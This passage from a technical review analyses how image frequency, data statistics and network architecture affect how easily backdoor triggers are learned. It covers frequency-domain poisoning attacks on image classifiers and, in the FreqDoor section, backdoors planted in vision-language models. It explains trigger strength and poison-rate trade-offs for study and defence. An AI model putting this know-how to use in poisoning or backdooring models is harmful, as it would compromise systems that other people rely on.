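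Cover examples change the function the network has to learn but not the trigger's pixels, so image frequency cannot explain the reversal. Without cover examples, the network only has to detect the trigger, because every triggered image has the attacker's label. Cover examples are triggered images that keep their own labels, so the network has to give different labels to some triggered images that look much alike. The target therefore varies more rapidly among triggered inputs, and spectral bias predicts slower learning. Simple label conflict predicts the same thing, because each cover example reduces the benefit of learning the trigger. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the number of cover examples fixed and compare choosing them at random with choosing them by an obvious feature, such as brightness. The share of conflicting labels would be the same, but a much simpler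 rule would fit the labels when the choice depends on brightness.

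## Moving a trigger from low to high image frequency

A fairer test of image frequency keeps the kind of pattern fixed and varies its frequency. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) came close to this with FTrojan, an attack whose trigger is a change to one or two DCT coefficients.

They first convert an image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels. In each colour channel, they add a fixed number, the magnitude, to the chosen DCT coefficient and then convert the image back. Every poisoned image therefore gets the same faint cosine pattern in colour. Changing the coefficient's index changes little besides the pattern's image frequency. The DCT preserves lengths, so the same magnitude gives the same trigger strength at every index, apart from rounding and clipping.

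The paper measures the change to an image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, this is

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared change})$$

in decibels, so a higher value means a weaker trigger. On CIFAR-10, the PSNR was 43.5 for a trigger at index (15,15) and also for one at (31,31). That corresponds to a norm of about 0.37, far below the 2.84 of the patch that Tajalli and colleagues used. By the earlier bound, a detector for either trigger needs function frequencies of at least about 1.35 cycles per unit of distance. If one of them is nevertheless easier to learn, the reason must lie elsewhere.

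For the sweep, Wang and colleagues used a magnitude of 30, a poison rate of 5% and a network with six convolutional layers. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

| DCT index | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,6) | 84.16% | 84.12% | 81.49% | 94.60% |
| (4,4) | 70.85% | 84.59% | 44.71% | 94.79% |
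| (8,8) | 13.72% | 82.79% | 77.11% | 95.77% |
| (8,20) | 96.91% | 85.49% | 94.63% | 96.11% |
| (12,12) | 90.36% | 86.44% | 96.65% | 97.11% |
| (12,16) | 99.36% | 86.95% | 91.75% | 96.69% |
| (20,20) | 99.71% | 85.95% | 95.21% | 96.60% |
| (24,24) | 99.58% | 86.76% | 94.27% | 96.62% |
| (28,28) | 99.94% | 86.95% | 98.73% | 96.66% |

Triggers at higher image frequencies had higher success rates on both data sets. If networks learned smoother triggers first, the low-frequency triggers would have succeeded more often.

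The low-frequency triggers also lowered clean accuracy more. Without an attack, it was 87.12% on CIFAR-10 and 97.20% on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, the trigger at (8,8) lowered it by more than four points and the one at (28,28) by 0.2 points. Zeng and colleagues' filtered patterns had the same side effect, probably for the same reason.

However, success does not rise steadily with frequency. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 84% to 71% to 14% over the first three rows and then jumps to 97%. On GTSRB the low point is at (4,4), not (8,8). The 14% may mean the network hardly learned the trigger. A tenth of CIFAR-10 test images already belong to the attacker's class, so if the test included them, a network without a backdoor would score about 10%.

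These dips are hard to interpret. The paper gives one number for each index, with no repeated runs. It also finds that success becomes high once the magnitude passes a threshold. If magnitude 30 is close to that threshold for the low indices, small differences in difficulty could produce large differences in success.

The paper's text lists (8,16) among the low frequencies, but its results table has (2,6) instead. If the text is right, the GTSRB results rise from 45% to 77%, 81% and 95%, and most of the irregularity disappears. The dip at (8,8) on CIFAR-10 would remain either way.

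### Easy attacks hide the difference

In the paper's main experiments, the triggers at (15,15) and (31,31) look equally learnable. Both reached a 99.90% success rate on CIFAR-10. Across five data sets, the (31,31) trigger did better on three, the same on one and worse on one, and the two never differed by more than about two percentage points. Nearly all of these success rates are above 98%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

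The difference does appear when the attack is harder. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the correct labels on the poisoned images, as SIG and CL do. They raised the magnitude to 50 and, as in CL, added adversarial noise. The trigger at (15,15) then succeeded 53.33% of the time and the one at (31,31) succeeded 94.89% of the time, with a PSNR of 37.8 for both. The (31,31) pattern is close to the one-pixel checkerboard.

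A lower poison rate might also have shown the difference. When both coefficients were changed together, poisoning 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (50 images) was enough for a high success rate, while GTSRB needed about 1%. The paper does not repeat the frequency sweep at such rates.

### Random noise in low and high bands

A single cosine is an unusual trigger, and its result might depend on the particular index. Rao, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, used random noise in a whole band of coefficients instead. If $F$ is the DCT, they turn an image $x$ into

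$$\hat x=F^{-1}\left[F(x)+\rho\,u\odot m\right]$$

where $u$ is a fixed set of random numbers between $-1$ and 1, $m$ selects the band and $\rho$ sets the intensity. In the high band, an intensity of 0.06 was enough for a high attack success rate. In the low band it took 0.8, and the success rate was still lower.

The intensity applies to each coefficient, so the comparison is fair only if the bands are about the same size, and they may not be. The low band contains the coefficients with both indices below a cutoff, and the high band those with both indices above it. (A coefficient such as (2,30) belongs to neither.) The paper states a cutoff only for a related experiment, where it is a third of the image width. On a 32 by 32 image, that gives $11^2=121$ low coefficients and $21^2=441$ high ones. The ratio of trigger energies, low to high, is then

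$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.06}\right)^2\times\frac{121}{441}\approx 49$$

which means that the low-frequency trigger had about seven times the norm. Looking only at the intensities would suggest a factor of 13.

The low-frequency noise almost certainly needed much more energy, though the exact factor is uncertain. This conclusion does not depend much on the cutoff. With a cutoff at half the image width, the bands are nearly equal in size and the energy ratio is about 200. The two triggers would have equal energy only if the low band had about four coefficients.

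Rao and colleagues also removed the low frequencies from a patch trigger, keeping only its changes to coefficients with both indices in the upper half of the range. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 99.99% to 99.82%. On Tiny-ImageNet it rose from 97.17% to 99.16%, and in a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolution, it rose from 93.77% to 99.12%.

This comparison is useful because deleting coefficients can only weaken a trigger (again ignoring clipping). A solid 3 by 3 square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image would keep well under 1% of its energy after the deletion. The patch in these experiments may have had finer detail and kept more. Either way, the networks learned the trigger without the smooth part of the patch.

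### Evidence on training speed

Most of these results are success rates at the end of training, but Rao and colleagues also plot accuracy over 200 epochs and draw two conclusions about learning speed from the curves.

In one experiment, networks trained on the high-frequency part of every image, clean and poisoned, learned the backdoor quickly and applied it to new images. They also fitted the clean training images, but mostly by memorising them, as their limited accuracy on new clean images shows.

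Keeping only the low-frequency part of the WaNet warp trigger did not produce a working backdoor. Adding middle and high frequencies raised the success rate and sped up fitting.

Both observations fit the idea that high-frequency triggers are quick to learn, but they are weak evidence for it. The paper describes the speeds in words and does not report the number of epochs needed to reach a given success rate. Widening the band also makes the trigger stronger, which should make it faster to learn at any frequency. The intensity experiment has a similar problem, because it measures the strength at which triggers in each band start to work and does not compare training time at equal strength.

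Part of the paper's reasoning also confuses the two meanings of frequency. It cites *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* as a mathematical proof that networks memorise the low-frequency components of images first, but that theorem concerns function frequency and implies nothing about which image components come first. Because of this misreading, Rao and colleagues treat backdoors as an exception, which they explain by arguing that low image frequencies are closely tied to the original labels. Their experimental results don't depend on the theorem.

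### The same noise at equal strength

The closest thing to a clean test is a small experiment in the appendix of Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*. They took a 3 by 3 block of random numbers, scaled it to a fixed norm and added it to the low, middle or high region of the DCT spectrum. All three triggers therefore had the same strength and the same number of coefficients. The network was a ResNet-18 and the data set was CIFAR-10. Attack success rates were as follows:

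| Norm | Low region | Middle region | High region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.12% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 95.89% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 99.04% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues call the effect of the frequency region modest. That is fair in percentage points for the two stronger triggers, but when success rates are near 100%, a small gap between them can be a large relative difference in failure rates. At a norm of 0.25, the low-frequency trigger failed on 14% of images and the middle-frequency one on 0.04%. Even at four times the norm, and so sixteen times the energy, the low-frequency noise succeeded less often than the weakest middle-frequency noise.

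This agrees with the results of Rao and colleagues in direction and, very roughly, in size. Its main weakness is that it appears to use only one block of noise, in one place, for each region. In the FTrojan sweep, success differed by 70 points between two indices both classed as low, so one block may not represent its region well.

### Low-frequency triggers that work

Several attacks nevertheless use low image frequencies successfully. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) restricts the trigger to about the lowest 18% of the spectrum and changes only three coefficients. Its attack, LFBA, reached a 99.88% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 5%. The PSNR of 44.31 implies a trigger norm of about 0.34. The standard FTrojan trigger, which combines a middle and a high frequency, had a norm of 0.485 and reached a 99.82%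 success rate on the same network.

The results for the main attack in *LADDER* are similar. Its low-frequency trigger had a success rate of 99.95% with a norm of 0.32. The rate was 99.49% when the trigger was restricted to middle frequencies, 99.99% when it was restricted to high frequencies, and 99.94% when it could use the whole spectrum.

So a low-frequency trigger can be just as learnable as a high-frequency one, at a strength where single low-frequency cosines often failed. I.e., band alone does not settle the matter. The difference is that these triggers are the winners of a search. LFBA makes random changes to the choice of coefficients and their sizes and keeps the changes that help. LADDER keeps a population of ten triggers over twenty rounds, combining and altering them. Both methods judge a candidate by poisoning some data with it and briefly training a stand-in network, for 20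 epochs in the case of LADDER. They therefore select directly for triggers that a network learns in a short time. (Zeng and colleagues' most successful smooth trigger was also the product of an optimization.)

The best of some 200 candidates is a poor guide to a typical low-frequency pattern. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, unselected low-frequency noise with a norm of 0.5 reached 95.89%, while the selected trigger did better with a norm of 0.32. The two results are compatible if low-frequency triggers are harder to learn on average but vary a lot in difficulty.

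Qiao and colleagues also searched the whole spectrum for a trigger and reached 99.73% success, slightly less than with low frequencies alone. But the low-frequency result was already so close to 100% that a wider search could barely improve on it, and a larger space is harder to search with the same effort. It would be more informative to search each band for the weakest trigger that reaches, say, 90% success.

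Strength still matters for the selected triggers. When Qiao and colleagues cut the maximum change per coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1, the success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply. On GTSRB, with the maximum at 0.1, changing four coefficients instead of one raised the success rate from 77% to 92.8%.

### Filtering a trigger after training

The strongest apparent evidence for low frequencies comes from vision-language models, which take an image and a question or instruction and write text. In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) planted backdoors in three of these models, InstructBLIP, LLaVA and BLIP-2, by training only the small module that connects the image encoder to the language model. Their trigger mixes some of the amplitudes from another image's Fourier transform into those of the original image and leaves the phases unchanged. About 40% of the training examples carried it.

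To find out which frequencies mattered, they then restricted the trigger to one band at a time:

| Band | InstructBLIP | LLaVA | BLIP-2 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 29.23 |
| Middle | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 45.60 |
| High | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 47.68 |

Prodhan and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and changed only the trigger at test time, so the success rates show which part of the trigger these models had come to rely on. No model was trained on a trigger confined to the middle or high band, so the results don't show how easily a model would learn one. Although they appear to reverse the FTrojan sweep, the experiment measured something different.

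The triggers in different bands also differ in strength. Each 10-decibel drop in PSNR means a tenfold increase in trigger energy, so the low-frequency trigger had about 43 times the energy of the middle one and 70 times that of the high one. This is because the trigger replaces a fixed proportion of each amplitude, and photographs have by far their largest amplitudes at low frequencies.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that low trigger strength alone could explain the failures. Prodhan and colleagues used the full trigger and varied the share of the other image's amplitudes. When they reduced the share from 15% to 5%, InstructBLIP's success rate fell from 84.4% to 31.6%, and BLIP-2's fell from 89.6% to 24.4%. The PSNR at 5% was about 33. The middle-band trigger had about one-eighteenth the energy of the 5% version, so one would expect a success rate near zero at any frequency.

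Testing learnability would require training a separate model for each band and raising the mixing share in the middle and high bands until all three triggers had the same PSNR. Until someone runs that test, *FreqDoor* neither counts against the image-classifier results nor extends them to vision-language models.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

The prediction that networks learn smooth triggers more easily fails in these experiments. When researchers trained classifiers on unselected patterns of equal norm, the low-frequency ones usually did worse, and random low-frequency noise needed far more energy. But increasing the image frequency does not always make a trigger easier to learn. On CIFAR-10, the cosine at (4,4) beat the one at (8,8) by 57 points, and the selected low-frequency triggers did as well as any.

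Neither failure is evidence against spectral bias itself, because the bound on a detector's function frequency is the same for every image-frequency band at equal norm. None of these experiments systematically varies the data, the architecture or the optimizer, so we cannot tell from them which of the three causes the differences.

A clean experiment would first fix the trigger's norm, measured on the finished images. A single FTrojan coefficient changes CIFAR-10 pixels by less than two brightness levels out of 255 on average, so rounding to whole levels can noticeably alter the trigger. The colour channels matter as well. When Wang and colleagues applied the same magnitudes directly to red, green and blue, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.97% to 95.99%, but the trigger also had only about a third as much energy.

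Each band should have the same number of coefficients and many random patterns, with several training runs for each pattern. Otherwise, a pattern that happens to be easy or hard to learn can be mistaken for an effect of frequency. If a search picks the patterns, it should be equally thorough in every band.

The poison rate, the labelling of the poisoned images and the network should stay the same throughout. Data augmentation should be off, because it would make triggers more consistent in some frequency bands than in others. A horizontal flip leaves a cosine with an even horizontal index unchanged but reverses the sign of one with an odd index. Shifting an image by one pixel almost reverses the finest patterns but hardly affects the smoothest.

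Finally, the trigger should be weak enough, or the poison rate low enough, that success does not reach 100% in every band within an epoch or two. The researchers would record the success rate every few training steps, subtract the rate for a network without a backdoor, and report how many steps it takes to reach a fixed level, such as 50%. None of the five papers reports this step count.

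## How the spectrum of the data makes high-frequency triggers easy

How easily a network can recognise a trigger depends partly on how much clean images vary in the trigger's direction. Photographs vary a lot at low image frequencies and very little at high ones, so a change of a given strength stands out more at a high frequency. This could explain much of the advantage that high-frequency triggers had in the DCT experiments.

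Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, studied the statistics of natural images using pictures of trees, rocks and bushes. Das, Fotiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Image generation with shortest path diffusion*, measured the power spectrum, which is the average squared size of the Fourier coefficients at each frequency $f$. The spectrum fell as $1/f^{2.1}$ on CIFAR-10 and as $1/f^{2.05}$ on a 64 by 64 version of ImageNet.

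If the statistics of photographs are the same everywhere in the frame, the Fourier patterns are eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix, and the power at each frequency is the variance of the images along the pattern with that frequency. Under a $1/f^2$ law, the images have a hundredth of the variance along a pattern with ten times the frequency.

In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) looked at individual Fourier coefficients across all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Most were nearly Gaussian, and different coefficients appeared close to independent. If they are independent, a network can't use an image's other coefficients to work out what a coefficient would have been without the trigger.

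The decline may be steeper than $1/f^2$. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) ranks the directions in CIFAR-10 by variance and finds that the variance falls as the rank to the power $-1.35$ between ranks 11 and 200. The number of patterns below frequency $f$ grows as $f^2$, so a $1/f^2$ law would give a power of about $-1$, while $-1.35$ corresponds to roughly $1/f^{2.7}$. This measurement isn't strictly comparable with the $1/f^2$ one, since it covers only part of the spectrum and probably mixes the three colour channels.

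### A linear detector

A model with a single weight is enough to show the effect. Let $s=v\cdot x$ be an image's score for the trigger pattern $v$, as before. Suppose clean scores have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the trigger adds $\alpha$ to the score of a share $\pi$ of the images. The model outputs $ws$, with no intercept, and training pushes this output towards 1 on poisoned images and 0 on clean ones. The average squared error is

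$$L(w)=\tfrac12\left[(\pi\alpha^2+\sigma^2)\,w^2-2\pi\alpha\,w+\pi\right]$$

which is smallest at $w=\pi\alpha/(\pi\alpha^2+\sigma^2)$. Adding the trigger to an image raises the output by $R=w\alpha$, so the trained model's response to the trigger is

$$R^*=\frac{\pi\alpha^2}{\pi\alpha^2+\sigma^2}$$

of the target value of 1. A larger weight brings the poisoned images closer to their target, but it also amplifies the variation in every image's score, and nearly all the images are clean.

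For a poison rate of $\pi=0.05$ and a trigger strength of $\alpha=1$, the response is 0.048 if $\sigma^2=1$ and 0.83 if $\sigma^2=0.01$, the variance at ten times the frequency. Adding an intercept replaces $\pi$ with $\pi(1-\pi)$ in the formula, which barely changes the responses (0.045 and 0.83).

The curve that Das and colleagues fitted allows a similar estimate for real images. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it gives a variance of about 0.26 at 3 cycles per image width and 0.009 at 15 cycles, in one colour channel of CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 5%, a pattern with a norm of 0.37, about the strength of the single-coefficient FTrojan triggers, would get a response of 0.03 at 3 cycles and 0.43 at 15 cycles.

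The problem remains even if a real classifier applies a threshold to the score instead of responding in proportion to it. With $\sigma^2=1$, the trigger moves the score by one standard deviation. If scores are Gaussian and 5% of images carry the trigger, the threshold that minimizes errors lies 3.4 standard deviations above the clean mean and catches 0.7% of triggered images. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, the trigger moves the score by ten standard deviations, and the best threshold misses about one triggered image in a million.

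### Speed and final success can disagree

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the response to the trigger follows

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\eta\left[\pi\alpha^2-(\pi\alpha^2+\sigma^2)R\right],\qquad R(t)=R^*\left(1-e^{-\eta(\pi\alpha^2+\sigma^2)t}\right)$$

if the weight starts at zero. At the start $R=0$, so the response grows at the rate $\eta\pi\alpha^2$, whatever the value of $\sigma^2$. Clean variation slows the growth only once the model has begun to respond. The two cases from above, with $\pi=0.05$ and $\alpha=1$, then compare as follows.

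| | Low frequency, $\sigma^2=1$ | High frequency, $\sigma^2=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth rate | $0.05\,\eta$ | $0.05\,\eta$ |
| Final response | 0.048 | 0.83 |
| Time to 95% of final response | $2.9/\eta$ | $50/\eta$ |
| Time to a response of 0.04 | $1.7/\eta$ | $0.8/\eta$ |
| Time to a response of 0.5 | Never | $15/\eta$ |

Which trigger the model learns faster depends on the definition of "faster". The response to the low-frequency trigger levels off about 17 times sooner because its final level is much lower, but the response to the high-frequency trigger reaches any fixed level first. Ranking the triggers by when the success rate stops rising could therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by the number of steps to 50% success, and the first few steps alone might show no difference.

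The exponent also connects this to the kernel account. In a linear model, the eigenvalue for a Fourier pattern is the variance of the data along it, here $\pi\alpha^2+\sigma^2$. Low image frequencies have large eigenvalues, which helps explain why networks trained on photographs often learn them early. But the eigenvalue only determines how fast the model approaches its best fit, which is poor when the clean data vary a lot along the trigger's pattern.

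### Trigger strength in units of clean variation

Most triggers combine many image frequencies, so they have no single $\sigma^2$. For these, the natural measure of size is the Mahalanobis norm, which measures a change in units of the data's own variation. For a trigger $\alpha v$ and clean data with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is $\alpha T$, where

$$T=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

If $v$ is a single Fourier pattern, then $T=1/\sigma$. For a mixture, $T^2$ is the average of $1/\sigma^2$ over the frequencies in the pattern, weighted by their share of its energy. Suppose 90% of a trigger's energy lies where $\sigma^2=1$ and 10% where $\sigma^2=0.01$. Then $T^2=0.9+10=10.9$, so $T\approx3.3$, and the trigger counts as 3.3 times larger than a purely smooth one of equal Euclidean norm. Almost all of $T^2$ comes from the 10% of energy at high frequencies. This fits Rao and colleagues' finding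 that patch triggers kept working after they deleted the low frequencies.

Seddik and Seddik built their small model around this quantity. It has two equally common classes with Gaussian noise, and $\pi$ is the poisoned share of one of them. For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, success in the linear case depends on $e=\pi\alpha^2T^2$ when poison is rare, through the fraction $e/(e+2)$. This is the response formula from above, with half the poison rate because only one class contains poison. For the feature-learning model, $\pi\alpha^4T^4$ takes its place. Each of the two budget curves from earlier therefore gains a factor of $1/T$:

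$$\alpha_{\text{linear}}\propto\frac{1}{T}\,\pi^{-1/2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}}\propto\frac{1}{T}\,\pi^{-1/4}$$

A trigger along a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation needs a tenth of the strength. An attacker could instead keep the strength fixed and use about 100 times less poison for the linear model and 10,000 times less for the feature-learning one.

The paper's exact formula for the linear model also gives attack success rates. In one example, a clean model separates two classes with 93% accuracy, the trigger has strength 1, and 5% of the whole training set is poisoned. The attack success rate is then 14% for $T=1$ and 94% for $T=10$. The clean model would already give the attacker's label to 7% of these inputs.

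The paper's text describes triggers along high-variance directions as needing less strength, but its formula implies that they need more. Along an eigenvector, $T=1/\sigma$, and the required strength is proportional to $1/T$, so it increases with $\sigma$.

Seddik and Seddik tested the two powers of $\pi$ experimentally. They estimated the class means and covariance of three pairs of image classes, such as ships and birds from CIFAR-10, and drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values. At each poison rate, they searched for the weakest trigger that reached 60% or 90% success. The fitted powers were close to $-1/2$ for the linear model and $-1/4$ for the feature-learning one. But the trigger always pointed in the direction of largest variance, so these experiments can't show whether triggers in directions with less variance are easier to learn.

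With 1% of the source class poisoned and a strength of 3, the CIFAR-10 attack succeeded 97% of the time on the feature-learning model and 28% on the linear one. The linear model classified only 66% of clean inputs correctly, so 28% is probably no higher than its ordinary error rate. The feature-learning model classified 72% of clean inputs correctly. In the theory, the two models have the same clean accuracy when poison is rare, so they may differ here in more than their ability to detect the trigger.

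Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, reached the same conclusion about direction without assuming a linear model. They bounded the errors of a model trained on poisoned data and asked when these errors shrink as fast with more data as a clean model's errors. For Gaussian classes and a trigger of fixed Euclidean norm, the best trigger lies along the direction of smallest variance. If clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any strength works there. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) makes the related argument that triggers that differ between images dominate more easily where clean data are sparse.

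Their simulation used two Gaussian classes in a plane, with a variance of 3 along the line joining the class centres and 0.5 perpendicular to it. They tried triggers at five angles, and those perpendicular to the line gave the lowest error on triggered inputs. That direction has the smallest variance, but it also contains no information about the class, so the low error could be due to either property or both.

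For four attacks on CIFAR-10, Wang, Kundu and colleagues divided the change each attack makes along each dimension by the data's standard deviation in that dimension. The WaNet warp and two newer triggers caused larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than the BadNets patch did. The researchers take this as support for the theory. However, they did not compare success rates at equal strength, and in other experiments the patch is one of the easiest triggers to learn.

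### From variance to image frequency

Neither paper varies image frequency, so applying their results to the DCT experiments is an inference that combines a theory about variance with the measured spectrum of photographs. The random-noise experiment of Rao and colleagues provides a rough check. With a cutoff at a third of the image width and a $1/f^2$ spectrum, low-frequency noise needs about 3.7 times the norm of high-frequency noise to have the same Mahalanobis norm. With a $1/f^{2.7}$ spectrum, the factor is about 5.6. The experiment suggested a factor of about seven or more, although that estimate depends on the same uncertain cutoff. The spectrum may therefore explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

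One result in the FTrojan sweep doesn't fit this inference. On CIFAR-10, the trigger at (8,8) did far worse than the one at (4,4), even though photographs should vary less at (8,8).

The low-frequency triggers that succeeded after a search are less of a problem for this explanation. Clean images vary less in some low-frequency directions than in others, and a search can find those directions. For example, the three colour channels of a photograph mostly rise and fall together, so clean images vary less along a smooth pattern that makes an image redder and less blue than along one that makes it brighter. Whether the searches found such directions is unknown.

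A direct test would scale each trigger to the same Mahalanobis norm, which for single cosines means making the strength proportional to $\sigma$. If the spectrum of the data fully explains the effect, success should then no longer depend on image frequency. Any remaining trend would have to come from something else, such as the architecture or the class labels. Another version of the test would rescale the images so that every frequency has equal variance, which would be closer to the conditions of the earlier symmetry argument.

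### Class information at low frequencies

Low frequencies also carry much of the information about what a photograph shows. When an attacker relabels a frog as an airplane, the trigger has to override the evidence for "frog". Rao and colleagues explained their results this way. They took the idea from *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which compared training on correct labels with training on randomly shuffled ones.

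Wang, Wu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and another with shuffled labels. The first trained for 100 epochs, and the second needed 300 to reach a similar training accuracy. During training, they tested both on blurred copies of the training images that kept only the Fourier coefficients within a certain radius of zero frequency. A radius of 4 keeps about 5% of the coefficients. After one epoch, the network with correct labels already classified about 40% of these radius-4 copies correctly. The network with shuffled labels barely learned to classify them at any point.

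The images were the same in both cases, so a network learns low-frequency content first only if it helps predict the labels. The first-epoch comparison is a little unfair, since a network that needs 300 epochs to memorise its labels has learned very little after one. The stronger evidence is that the second network eventually fit the full images and still failed on the blurred ones.

The researchers conjecture that low frequencies reduce the loss fastest early in training because their relationship to the labels holds across many images. To test this, they trained networks on images containing only low or only high frequencies and measured accuracy on ordinary test images. Every network classified at least 93% of its own training set correctly.

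| Cutoff radius | Test accuracy, trained below the cutoff | Test accuracy, trained above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. These results probably understate how much class information high frequencies contain, because the test images had strong low-frequency content that the networks in the last column had never seen. The same paper shows eight CIFAR-10 images that a normally trained ResNet-18 classified correctly from their high frequencies alone but misclassified from their low frequencies alone.

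The low-frequency content of relabelled poisoned images predicts their original label rather than the assigned one, as in the shuffled data. But because these images share a trigger, the network doesn't have to memorise each one, provided the trigger outweighs the original content.

Class information does not always work against the attacker, though. In Seddik and Seddik's model without any poison, the probability that a triggered input gets the attacker's label is

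$$\Phi(-S-\alpha T\rho)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $S$ measures how well the classes separate, and $\rho$ is the cosine between the trigger and the direction from the attacker's class to the original one, both measured in units of the data's variation. With $S=1.5$ and $\alpha T=2$, a trigger unrelated to the classes ($\rho=0$) gives a rate of 7%. The rate rises to 31% if the trigger points partly towards the attacker's class ($\rho=-0.5$) and falls to 0.6% if it points equally far the other way ($\rho=0.5$).

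If most class information lies at low frequencies, low-frequency triggers should differ more than high-frequency ones do, because some would resemble the attacker's target class and others the class they have to override. This agrees with the results for smooth triggers, where random patterns often did badly and optimized ones did very well.

### Networks learn the most distinctive frequencies

Ordinary classification tasks also provide evidence that the data determine which image frequencies a network learns first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) created four synthetic data sets of 32 by 32 images, each with four classes, and divided the spectrum into four bands from low to high. In each data set, one class used only one band, which differed between data sets. Two other classes used the remaining three bands, and the last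 class used all four.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each data set and measured how well it recognised each class during the first 500 training steps. It learned the single-band class first every time, even when that class contained only the highest frequencies. The next class it learned was marked by eight diagonal frequencies that they had removed from all other classes. This marker is much like a backdoor trigger because it appears in only one class.

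The network might have learned to recognise the highest-band images by their lack of low frequencies, since they are the only images without any. The experiment still shows that a class without low-frequency content can be the easiest to learn, but not that the network relied on the high frequencies themselves.

Similar behaviour appeared with photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Zebra images have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies because of the stripes, and hummingbird images have less energy than the other classes across nearly the whole spectrum. A ResNet-18 learned to identify these two classes faster than the rest.

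The network also came to rely on small sets of frequencies, which the paper calls frequency shortcuts. When Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues filtered images to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for recognising zebras, the network still recognised 80% of zebras. It also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2% without filtering. In the same test for container ships, it recognised 54% of the ships and mislabelled 19% of the other images as container ships.

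Training the network on images with altered textures removed its shortcut for zebras but gave it a strong one for Siamese cats, which the researchers attribute to shape. The network correctly classified 98% of the Siamese cats from their top 5% of frequencies, but also classified 55% of the other images as Siamese cats. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio later found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet data set (*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, 2025).

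None of these shortcut experiments used poisoned data or held the strength of the distinctive frequencies fixed. They do suggest that whether a trigger is smooth or jagged matters less than how clearly it separates the poisoned images from everything else in the training set. High frequencies usually make that separation easier in photographs, but a jagged trigger could be much harder to learn in a data set full of fine texture.

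## How network architecture changes which frequencies are easy

Convolutional networks learn some image frequencies more easily than others even when the data favour none. The earlier symmetry argument covers only fully connected networks, whose first layer can undo any rotation of pixel space. A convolutional layer can't undo most rotations, because it applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and after most rotations no small filter gives the same output as the original.

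The brightness shift and the checkerboard show where the symmetry breaks. Away from the image's borders, a filter with weights $w_{a,b}$ responds to the brightness shift with the same number at every position, proportional to $\sum w_{a,b}$. Its response to the checkerboard at position $(x,y)$ is proportional to

$$(-1)^{x+y}\sum_{a,b}(-1)^{a+b}\,w_{a,b}$$

With random Gaussian weights, both sums have the same distribution, so the filter alone doesn't favour either pattern. But the checkerboard response changes sign from each position to the next, so averaging the responses over 2 by 2 blocks (average pooling) cancels it completely while preserving the brightness shift. A ReLU before the pooling lets part of the checkerboard signal through, because it removes the negative responses and keeps the positive ones.

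### Data separable along one direction

To measure such preferences separately from the data, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built artificial data sets in which a single pattern $v$ determines the class:

$$x=\varepsilon y v+w$$

Here $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $w$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction except $v$, where it is zero. Each data set had 10,000 grey training images of 32 by 32 pixels and used a different Fourier pattern as $v$. A rotation can turn any of these data sets into any other, so they should be equally easy for a method without built-in preferences. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, classified every test image correctly at every noise level.

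They trained four convolutional networks, the small early LeNet and the larger VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, for 20 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\sigma=3$, the two classes differ by a distance of 2, while the noise has a norm of about 96. All the networks except LeNet fitted nearly all the training images, but they did well on new images only for some patterns, and DenseNet-121 for only a few. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the pattern's image frequency rose, and the easy frequencies differed between architectures.

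Some patterns also took far more training steps than others to reach a small loss, even with much less noise ($\sigma=0.5$). When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used random patterns instead of Fourier patterns, accuracy was about the same for most patterns, presumably because each random pattern mixes easy and hard frequencies. The architecture should therefore matter less for a trigger made of random pixels than for one made of a single cosine.

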